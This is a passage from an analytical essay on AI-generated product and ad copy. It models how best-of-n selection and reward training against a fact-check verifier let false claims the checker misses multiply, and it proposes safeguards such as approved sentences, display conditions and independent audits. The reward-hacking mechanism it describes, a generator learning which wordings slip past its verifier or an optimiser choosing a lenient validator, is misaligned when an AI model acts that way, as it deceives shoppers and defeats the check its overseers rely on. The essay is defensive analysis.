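A shop that published survivors at random would mislead readers at this rate. An optimiser publishes the survivor with the highest score. In the extreme case, a false survivor always outsells a true one, so the winner of *n* survivors is true only if all *n* are true:

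P(winner false) = 1 − (1 − 5/905)^*n*

This gives about 10% for 20 survivors and about 67% for 200, with the same check and the same generator.

In a milder case, the scores of true copy follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and false copy scores one standard deviation higher on average. Before anyone looks at the score, the odds that a survivor is false are 5 to 900. A score of 3 is three standard deviations above the mean for true copy but only two above the mean for false copy, so it is more likely to come from false copy by a factor of:

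e^(−2²/2) / e^(−3²/2) = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2

Multiplying the odds by this factor gives 5/900 × 12.2 ≈ 0.068, which is a probability of 0.068/1.068, or about 6%. Averaging over all the scores a winner could have gives the last column of this table.

| Published text | False copy always wins | False copy scores one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|---|
| Random survivor | 0.55% | 0.55% |
| Winner of 20 | 10% | 2.5% |
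| Winner of 200 | 67% | 5.5% |

Even in the milder case, the winner of 200 is false ten times as often as a random survivor.

The starting figure of 10% is an average, and the rate will be much higher for some products. If the generator has to answer a search for "magnesium for sleep", perhaps 90% of its drafts will contain a false claim. Out of 1,000 drafts, the same check then passes 45 false ones and 100 true ones, so 31% of the drafts that pass are false before the optimiser selects any.

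Programmers face a similar problem when they let a model write solutions until one passes a set of tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that less accurate models had a higher rate of false positives, meaning wrong programs that passed. Further attempts can't lower that rate, and the best number of attempts was often below ten because false positives do harm. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same link between accuracy and false positives on three other sets of programming tasks.

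### Training changes the miss rate

Selection can only choose from drafts the generator already produces. If a wording turns up once in a million drafts, a shop that always publishes the best of 200 will publish it at most once in 5,000 times, whereas training can make the generator produce that wording often.

The training objective described earlier was the reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. Without the length term, the ideal solution multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealised form of reinforcement learning.

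The rewards in the "free shipping" example were 3.60 for the honest text, 1.70 for the false text if the verifier caught it and 3.70 if it didn't. Applied to a generator with 10% false drafts, they give:

| Drafts | Before training | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 96.1% | 54.8% |
| False and caught | 9.5% | Almost none | Almost none |
| False and missed | 0.5% | 3.9% | 45.2% |
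| Share of false drafts that the check misses | 5% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With β at 0.05, training cuts the false share of the drafts from 10% to about 4%, but raises the false share of the published copy from 0.55% to 3.9%. The check now rejects almost nothing, which a shop could easily mistake for proof that the generator has stopped making false claims. The 5% miss rate was correct for the untrained generator's errors, but the trained generator no longer makes most of those errors.

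Real training stops well short of this ideal, and rewards vary from text to text, so the percentages only illustrate the direction. The generator also has to produce a false claim that the check misses before training can reinforce it. If 0.5% of drafts contain such a claim, about 4% of groups of eight drafts will include at least one, which is plenty in a training run over thousands of advertisements.

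### Research on over-optimised rewards

Machine-learning researchers use "over-optimisation" for the point at which raising an imperfect score starts to lower the quality it was meant to measure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised texts against the smaller models, and scored those texts with the large one. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

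For selecting the best of *n* texts, this formula fitted the true score, where *d* is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the starting model and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model:

true score = *d* × (*a* − *b* × *d*)

The score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

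Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes, including noise. If a reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance, only half of any apparent gain is real, but true quality still rises. They attribute the later fall in true quality mainly to texts so unlike the reward model's training data that its scores are no longer reliable.

Their results only partly support the claim that training is worse than selection. Training moved the model much further from its starting point, but the true score also rose higher than it did with selection before it declined. The danger for advertising comes from what the check misses, and their experiment had no separate check.

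An advertising reward also differs because clicks do not measure truth. The small reward models imitated the large one, so raising their scores at first raised the real score too. When copy is optimised for clicks, only the check accounts for truth, and misleading claims can increase from the start of training while sales rise.

Similar curves appear when developers train a model directly on pairs of better and worse texts, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

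More data improves true quality only slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain in true quality follows the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, raises that square root by only about 40%. Under their theory, the permitted distance from the starting model should also grow only with log *M*. A platform that trains harder without collecting far more data therefore risks over-optimisation.

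### Whether misleading copy sells better

Truthful scarcity messages can increase sales substantially. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* used a year of data on 190,696 products from a flash-sale retailer, which sells heavily discounted brands for short periods. The site showed the number of units left only when five or fewer remained, and it never restocked during a sale, so the scarcity was real. Hourly sales rose by 13.6% compared with similar products that had no message.

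This gives a seller with five units left a good reason to tell the truth, but not the shop with the magnesium tablets, which has 200 more packs on the way. Readers who see "Only 14 left" can't tell whether a delivery is due. If they believe the tablets are running out, the message will probably sell about as well as a true one. The premise compares misleading copy with the best honest copy for the same product, and honest copy for these tablets can't mention a shortage because there isn't one.

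The gain is probably smaller in ordinary shops. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it is less clear whether scarcity messages work when people buy things they need rather than bargains they come across. In *What works in e-commerce*, Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017) analysed more than 6,700 online experiments for Qubit, a website optimisation company. The average gains were 2.9% for messages about low stock, 2.3% for messages about what other shoppers were doing and 1.5% for time limits, according to Marketing Dive. Qubit had an interest in showing that such techniques work, although the auditing firm PwC reviewed the research. These averages don't separate true messages from false ones.

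Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal's *Scarcity tactics in marketing* combined earlier studies and found that scarcity cues generally increase people's intention to buy. Intentions are weaker evidence than sales, because people can say yes in a survey without spending any money.

*Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* (2023) found that online offers such as "40% off for a limited time" may not have the positive effect seen in physical shops, apparently because online shoppers recognise them as a sales tactic. None of the researchers' attempts to reproduce the effect online raised sales, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Online Shoppers Aren't Falling for Exploding Deals*. Giving a reason outside the retailer's control, such as the customer's birthday or a change of season, sometimes helped. An optimiser can therefore gain from inventing a reason even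 when the deadline alone doesn't raise sales.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested which manipulative designs led people to buy a costly service. The abstract, reproduced by Deceptive Patterns, reports that "must act now" messages had no effect, while hidden information, trick questions and obstacles were particularly successful. Hidden information matters most here because checking whether each statement is literally true does not catch omissions.

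None of this evidence directly compares a false message with a true one for the same product. *The Time is Ticking* (2023) described the effects of false countdown timers on buying behaviour as "largely unknown". There is also evidence against the premise, since the last revision in Baidu's *Interactor* made copy much more accurate with almost no loss of predicted clicks. On balance, misleading copy probably has a small advantage for some products and none for many others. False claims can also increase without any such advantage, as they did in one model El and Zou trained, which sold no better afterwards.

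### Whether better verifiers solve the problem

Running a verifier repeatedly reduces only the random part of its error. If each run missed 5% of false statements independently, requiring every statement to pass two runs would reduce the misses to 0.25%. But a verifier that can't recognise an implied claim will miss it on every run.

Newer verifiers will also make fewer systematic mistakes. Suppose the miss rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, so about 0.055% of survivors are false. In the extreme case, the winner of 200 is false about 10% of the time, the same as the winner of 20 with the old verifier. With 2,000 survivors, the figure is back to 67%. A tenfold improvement in checking therefore offsets a tenfold increase in candidates, which a language model can easily produce.

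This calculation assumes that the remaining false passes still sell better, which may be wrong. If the new verifier misses only false statements about the colour of the box, an optimiser gains little by finding them. So the overall miss rate isn't very informative. A verifier that misses 2% of false statements, all of them about health, may be more dangerous than one that misses 10%, all about packaging.

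### Noisy tests and few variants

Most shops can't measure small differences between texts. Suppose 3% of visitors to the page for the magnesium tablets buy a pack, and a scarcity message raises this by Qubit's average of 2.9%, to 3.087%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the shop needs about 610,000 visitors for each version. At two sales a day, the page gets about 67 daily visitors, so the test would take 50 years.

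A shop can't easily rely on another test's result either, because a line that works on one page may have no effect on another. *An Empirical Meta-analysis of E-commerce A/B Testing Practices* found that price promotions worked best early in a visit and shipping promotions on product and checkout pages.

Noise weakens the selection of misleading copy but doesn't prevent it. Suppose that, in the milder case above, the measured score includes random noise as large as the real differences between texts. The advantage of false copy then shrinks from 1 to about 0.71 standard deviations of the measured score. A survivor that scores 3 on the new scale has about a 3.5% chance of being false, down from 6% without the noise but still six times the rate for a random survivor.

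Testing only a few variants does not prevent false winners. Even when an advertiser runs just five versions, as Meta's tool allows, the winner is false 2.7% of the time in the extreme case. At that rate, a shop with 1,000 products would publish about 27 false winners. Variants also accumulate over time, so a shop that tests 20 new texts every month and always keeps the best so far has chosen from 200 after ten months.

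Large platforms have far more data than a single shop because they can learn from millions of advertisements at once. AdLlama's reward model was only slightly better than guessing, but training applied its preferences to every text the generator wrote. When Aouad and colleagues tested noisy feedback, with about a third of the preference labels reversed, the true gain still followed the same pattern, though the fit was slightly worse. The objection from noise is therefore strong for a small shop that runs its own tests but weak for a platform that trains a generator on everybody's clicks.

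### Returns, complaints and lost trust

A seller that subtracts returned goods from sales might notice returns that a seller counting only clicks would miss. At the flash-sale retailer, products with a low-stock message had a 17.0% higher return rate. Because the overall return rate was just over 5%, this increase was less than one percentage point. Sales minus returns still rose by 12.5%.

A return there wiped out the whole margin on a sale. With sales up by 13.6%, the return rate *r* at which the message would stop paying is:

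1.136 × (1 − *r*) = 0.95

This gives about 16%, more than three times the usual rate. False messages might cause more returns than true ones, but they would have to cause far more. People who hurried to buy magnesium tablets also have little reason to return them, since the tablets are what they ordered.

A randomised experiment gives the objection more support. NYU Stern's *Only One Left at this Price!* describes a test with nearly 6,000 customers of a large Asian fashion retailer. Messages that put pressure on customers, such as "Only x products left", led to slightly higher sales than messages that helped them choose, such as "Check out the perfect size for you", but also to many returns. After the researchers subtracted returns, the helpful messages did just as well. This is compatible with the flash-sale result, which compared scarcity messages with no message. The experiment suggests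 that an optimiser that accounts for returns and has helpful alternatives would be less likely to select pressure messages.

Complaints are a less reliable penalty. In experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz, aggressive manipulation provoked a strong backlash but mild manipulation did not. An optimiser penalised for complaints would therefore learn to avoid aggressive manipulation but might keep a subtly misleading sentence.

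Sales tests leave out the costs that regulators can impose. CCS's *Three Online Retailers Caught Using False Urgency Tactics and Misleading Claims* reports that Singapore's competition and consumer authority found fake visitor counts, invented countdown timers and false discounts at three shops. Such a case can cost a company more than the messages earned, but the investigation usually comes long after the optimiser has selected the winning message.

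Lost trust could matter more than returns for a product that people buy repeatedly. Suppose honest copy attracts 100 customers who each buy four packs of magnesium tablets a year, or 400 packs in total. Misleading copy about low stock attracts 110 customers, but some later notice that the tablets never sell out and buy elsewhere, so the average falls to 3.6 packs. The shop then sells 396 packs, four fewer than with honest copy. To detect this, the shop would have to follow both groups for most of a year and keep showing each customer the same kind of copy. A test that ends after two weeks would show a 10% increase in sales.

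## Designs that limit what the optimiser can exploit

The argument that an optimiser will find what a check misses depends on four premises, and a shop can build its system so that some of them no longer hold. Six designs are available:

| Design | Premise it weakens |
|---|---|
| The optimiser only arranges approved sentences | The optimiser can reach misleading wordings |
| Copy that fails the check never appears | None, but high sales can no longer outweigh a failed check |
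| Verifiers and readers from outside the training audit the copy | The check's misses follow a pattern |
| The audit samples winning copy | The check's misses follow a pattern |
| Returns, complaints and cancellations count against copy | Nothing else penalises misleading copy |
| Every change in the record triggers a new check | The check's misses follow a pattern, here out-of-date copy |

None of them changes the fact that some misleading wording may sell better than the best honest copy.

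### Approved sentences in a free order

A shop can approve complete sentences, with slots for live values, and let the optimiser choose only the order, tone and layout. The optimiser varies the tone by choosing between approved versions, such as "Certified vegan" and "These tablets are certified vegan". It can't write new sentences, so it can't add an unapproved claim such as "ends tiredness", however many clicks that claim would attract.

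Six approved sentences can still form 1,956 different texts of one to six sentences, counting different orders separately. Many false impressions come from two neighbouring sentences, so a person can read the 30 ordered pairs instead of every text. Fifty sentences have 2,450 pairs, which take about 20 hours to read at 30 seconds each. Reading pairs misses impressions that build up over a whole text and facts that the optimiser has left out.

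In 2022, some search ads for Lottoland, a company that takes bets on lottery results, left out the mention of betting that it had agreed to include. Lottoland told the ASA that it had pinned the necessary terms in its Google account, but in rare cases Google's algorithm dropped them for lack of space. The ads then seemed to sell tickets for official lotteries, and the line "Support UK Charities Here" strengthened that impression. So a shop can't rely on pinning alone to keep a claim and its qualification together.

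### A condition for display

When a fact check is one term in a weighted score, a large enough gain in predicted CTR can outweigh a failure. With the weights assumed earlier for Baidu's *Interactor*, that gain was unrealistically large, but if passing the check were worth 0.05 points instead of 2, a gain of one percentage point would be enough. If copy must pass the check to be displayed, a higher predicted CTR cannot make up for a failure.

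This doesn't affect claims that the verifier misses, which still compete on predicted CTR. Keeping the verifier out of the training reward doesn't fully solve the problem either, because blocked copy never earns clicks, so a generator trained on displayed copy still learns which wordings get through.

The shop also needs fallback content to show when the check blocks a text or the verifier is offline. Plain product data, such as the name, price and composition, is enough. Without a fallback, every blocked text leaves an empty space on the page, and employees will be tempted to loosen the check.

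### Auditors from outside the training

In the earlier example with β = 0.05, about 39 of every 1,000 published texts were false after training, and the verifier used in training detected none of them. A second verifier that detected 60% of those errors would flag about 23. The shop could then add the pattern found in the flagged texts to its regular check.

The second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, so it should have its own written rules, which the test judge for *Interactor* did not. For the same reason, part of the audit should check what the copy leads readers to believe, using people who have never rated copy for the training.

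An audit can also lose its independence gradually. If a shop tests ten versions of its generator and releases the one with the best audit score, the audit has become part of the optimiser. The shop can reduce this problem by using the audit only to block a release and by recruiting new readers and writing new test questions each time.

### Auditing the winners

The audit should sample the copy that the optimiser has selected, because false statements can be much more common there than in the copy that merely passed the check. These are the results a shop could expect from 300 texts, using the milder case from the selection argument and assuming that auditors recognise every false text:

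| Sample | Share false | Expected number false | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts that passed the check | 0.55% | 1.7 | 19% |
| Winners of 20 | 2.5% | 7.5 | 0.05% |
| Winners of 200 | 5.5% | 16.5 | Practically none |

A shop that audits random texts has almost a one in five chance of finding nothing wrong, even though one in 18 of the texts it selects as the best of 200 candidates is false.

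If auditors check 300 winners and find no false ones, the shop can put an upper limit on the false share *p*. The chance of that result is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting it to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If more than 1% of winners were false, a sample of 300 would contain no false ones less than 5% of the time. One false winner in the sample raises the 95% upper limit to about 1.6%. To bring the limit back to 1%, the shop would need to check about 470 winners in total and find no others false.

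The calculation assumes that the winners are a random sample and that the auditors miss nothing. Reviewers in the study by Liu and colleagues caught only about 20 of 49 bad advertisements. At that detection rate, a clean sample of 300 would put the limit at about 2.4%. The texts also have to be reasonably independent. If all 300 come from three templates, the audit has effectively tested three texts with different numbers in them.

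Some winners reach far more readers than others, so the shop should sample them in proportion to how often each is displayed. The 1% is then the share of displays with false copy. The result no longer applies once the shop retrains the generator, because the new version may make different errors.

### Returns, cancellations and complaints

Suppose the shop earns €6 on every pack of magnesium tablets that a buyer keeps and loses €5 on every return. A plain text and a text that presses readers to hurry could perform like this:

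| | Plain text | Pressing text |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | 100 | 106 |
| Cancelled before dispatch | 1 | 4 |
| Returned | 1 | 3 |
| Kept | 98 | 99 |
| Profit | €583 | €579 |

An optimiser picks the plain text over the pressing text when it counts profit instead of orders. The shop could also subtract an amount for each complaint, though any figure would be arbitrary.

This design penalises only what customers notice and act on. It also slows the optimiser down. If customers have 30 days to return a pack, the shop can't finish scoring the copy for a one-week offer until weeks after the offer has ended.

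### Withdrawing copy when the record changes

Each stored text should have a list of the product data fields it depends on. When a field changes, the program finds every text that uses it, takes those texts down and checks them again. Otherwise a low-stock message that was accurate when it won its test could keep running after a delivery has made it misleading, because it still attracts the clicks the optimiser selects for.

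Prices can change faster than a web page is updated. Mason (2025), in *ASA monthly insights July 2025*, describes holiday listings whose prices moved with demand while the company's website couldn't update in real time. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the ASA told the travel company We Love Holidays to ensure its advertised prices were available and to use measures such as "from" prices and a note of the last update. Readers can see from a time stamp that a price may be old, but the price may still be unavailable.

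### Amazon's catalogue systems

Amazon uses several of these designs, although most of the evidence is the company's own statements. Amazon's *Going beyond AI assistants* describes a tool that writes product listings for sellers. One language model generates the listing and another validates it. The tool regenerates listings that fail, and sellers approve or edit the result before publication.

Amazon says sellers accept nearly 80% of the drafts with minimal edits. Elsewhere it puts the figure at about 90% and reports a 40% increase in "overall listing quality". Neither acceptance rate measures accuracy, since a seller may accept copy that flatters the product.

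The same team has an automated system that tries combinations of models, prompts and workflows to improve business metrics, including cost. If those combinations include the validator model, the system could select a lenient one because it approves more listings. A shop with a similar system should not let the optimiser choose or change its validator.

Another Amazon team, which maintains the product catalogue, uses small models to extract product attributes and others to criticise the results. When they disagree, a larger model investigates and writes a general lesson, which the system adds to later prompts. Returns, negative reviews and sellers' corrections feed into the same process and help correct the product data. The team warns against "rubber-stamp evaluators" that approve whatever the generator produces.

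It also recommends treating a falling disagreement rate as the main sign that the system is learning. That could be misleading in a system that optimises sales copy, because disagreement also falls when a generator learns which errors its evaluator misses. The risk is smaller for attributes such as dimensions, where a wrong value is less likely to increase sales. The team reports that error rates fell continuously but gives no figures.

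Evaluators don't necessarily look for false claims. Amazon uses one to flag product descriptions that are too generic or leave out features that matter to a particular customer. The company also runs A/B tests for some uses of its catalogue data. Amazon Science's *Evaluating the helpfulness of AI-enhanced catalogue data* explains that Amazon used these tests to validate a statistical model, which then estimated the effect of systems that make products easier to find, which is different from describing them accurately.

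### Google's controls on generated ads

Google guarantees that its generated ad text is relevant to the advertiser's products, and it uses quality models to check accuracy. On its help page, Google gives no error rate and advises advertisers to monitor the text themselves.

Google's *Use text guidelines with Performance Max and Search campaigns (beta)* describes two ways advertisers can restrict the text. They can exclude up to 25 exact words or phrases per campaign, but excluding "cheap" doesn't block its Japanese equivalent, and excluding "$" doesn't block prices. They can also add up to 40 instructions about meaning, which apply in every language. One of Google's examples, "Don't imply our products are discounted", covers implied claims as well as stated ones. Under another, Google won't show text that mentions a discount without "T&C apply" beside it.

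For the magnesium tablets, the shop could add instructions forbidding any mention of sleep, stock levels or sales rank. These instructions are fixed, so the shop can ban stock messages altogether but can't allow them only while stock is low. A new instruction also applies to existing generated text, which stops running if it doesn't comply. Switching off AI Max, the setting that includes text generation in search campaigns, withdraws all the generated text, according to Google's developer documentation.

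Advertisers often discover which words to exclude only after an error. Adalysis' *How to create effective AI Max text guidelines*, a software vendor's blog post, mentions a trademark specialist whom Google's text called a "USPTO lawyer". The firm then excluded the abbreviation, which stands for the US Patent and Trademark Office, a government agency. This is a single anecdote, so it can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur.

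### Whether legal liability is enough

UK regulators hold the advertiser responsible whatever tool wrote the copy. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* says the non-broadcast advertising code applies however an advertiser creates its content. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, which Cooley (2026) dates to 9 March 2026, says a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Lewis Silkin reports that the ASA's chief executive, Guy Parker, said at a panel in September 2026 that labelling an ad as AI-generated is no "get out of jail free card".

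Earlier rulings applied this principle to automated ads. In the ASA's *Phlo Technologies Ltd*, Google's system had generated the headline "Weight loss Injections" for an online clinic. The headline amounted to advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. In another case, Booking.com argued that Google had chosen the dates and price in an ad for a Sheffield hotel "From £28". Gordons' *ASA Upholds Complaint Against Hotel Booking Site* reports that the ASA still held Booking.com responsible, including for the accuracy of the price data it supplied.

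The ASA held Golden Vape, an e-cigarette seller, responsible for an ad that the company said it had neither created nor authorised. Another website had generated the ad from Golden Vape's eBay listing, according to RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen*. Google also places responsibility on advertisers, pointing out in the ASA's *SFJ Group Ltd* (2026) that its terms require them to follow the rules.

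One could conclude that no particular design is necessary. A seller that risks a fine of up to 10% of global turnover has a strong reason to prevent false claims and knows its products better than a regulator. A small shop may need only a few fixed sentences, and detailed technical requirements would burden it for little benefit. Regulators who judge the result can also keep applying the same law as technology changes. The UK has left technical methods largely to voluntary guidance, such as the Advertising Association's *Best Practice Guide for the Responsible Use of Generative AI in Advertising* (2026).

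But liability usually takes effect after people have read the copy. Phlo's ad appeared in December 2024, and the ruling followed in July 2025. Phlo removed the ad and tightened its reviews, which suggests that liability changes what companies do, but the company had to discover the problem first. Liability gives sellers a good reason to adopt some of the six designs, but it can't replace them.

### What the designs cost

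Approved sentences make copy more repetitive and rule out any better honest wording that a generator might have found. New sentences have to wait for a reviewer, so a shop reacts more slowly to a heatwave or a competitor's offer.

Strict controls also block truthful copy. Google warns that badly chosen instructions can remove a large number of good texts and reduce a campaign's performance. The shop can have people review a sample of blocked texts to estimate how many were wrongly blocked, and it can relax the rules for claims that do little harm.

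Audits are expensive for a small shop, but one with only 40 winning texts can check them all. A platform with millions of winners can afford a sample much larger than 300, and it needs one because even if only 1% were false, that would be tens of thousands of texts.

### A configuration for the magnesium tablets

Suppose the shop sells the tablets in the EU, charges no extra fees and has confirmed the vegan certificate in The Vegan Society's register. It approves seven sentences:

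| Approved sentence | Condition at display | Today |
|---|---|---|
| "100 mg of magnesium per daily dose" | The composition is current | Available |
| "{now}, {pct}% below our lowest price in the 30 days before the reduction ({low})" | The discount function returns a sentence | Available: €18, 5%, €19 |
| "{now} until Sunday, 23:59" | No similar offer within 28 days before or after | Withheld: the €19 price may have had a deadline |
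| "Only {stock} left in our shop" | Fewer days of cover than days until the delivery | Withheld: seven days of cover, four until the delivery |
| "Magnesium contributes to normal muscle function" | At least 56.25 mg per daily dose, and the entry is still on the approved-claims list | Available |
| "Certified vegan by The Vegan Society" | Valid certificate, confirmed within the past day, for the current recipe | Available |
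| "Second in packs sold among our magnesium products last month" | The rank for the completed month is two | Available |

The price sentence must always appear. The optimiser may add any of the other four sentences, in any order, and choose one of three approved layouts. That gives 261 possible texts and, with the three layouts, 783 versions of the page. Before the test starts, a reviewer reads all 20 ordered pairs of sentences and the longest texts.

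The tablets get about 67 visitors a day, so each of the 783 versions would get one visitor about every 12 days, which is too few for the shop to find the best version for the tablets alone. It could instead test three orderings across all its supplements, with the price, the composition or the health claim first. It would score them by profit after cancellations and returns, once the return period is over.

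Whenever the page loads, a program checks every sentence's conditions and removes any sentence that fails one. If the price sentence fails, the page shows only the product's name, current price and composition. Every quarter, people who did not help approve the sentences audit 300 winning texts from across the shop, sampled in proportion to how often each was displayed. In the same review, a sample of readers answers questions about the most common texts.

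Several events change what the optimiser may use:

| Event | Effect on the copy |
|---|---|
| The supplier postpones the delivery to nine days from now | "Only 14 left in our shop" becomes available, because stock lasts seven days |
| The offer ends on Sunday night | The discount sentence disappears and the price returns to €24 |
| The manufacturer changes a supplier or the recipe | The vegan sentence disappears until The Vegan Society approves the change |
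| The EU amends the entry on muscle function | The health sentence disappears until someone has reviewed it |
| The certificate expires on 31 March 2027 | The vegan sentence disappears unless the register shows a renewal |

Today, the page could read:

> These tablets provide 100 mg of magnesium per daily dose. They cost €18, which is 5% below our lowest price in the 30 days before the reduction (€19). Magnesium contributes to normal muscle function. The Vegan Society has certified the tablets as vegan.
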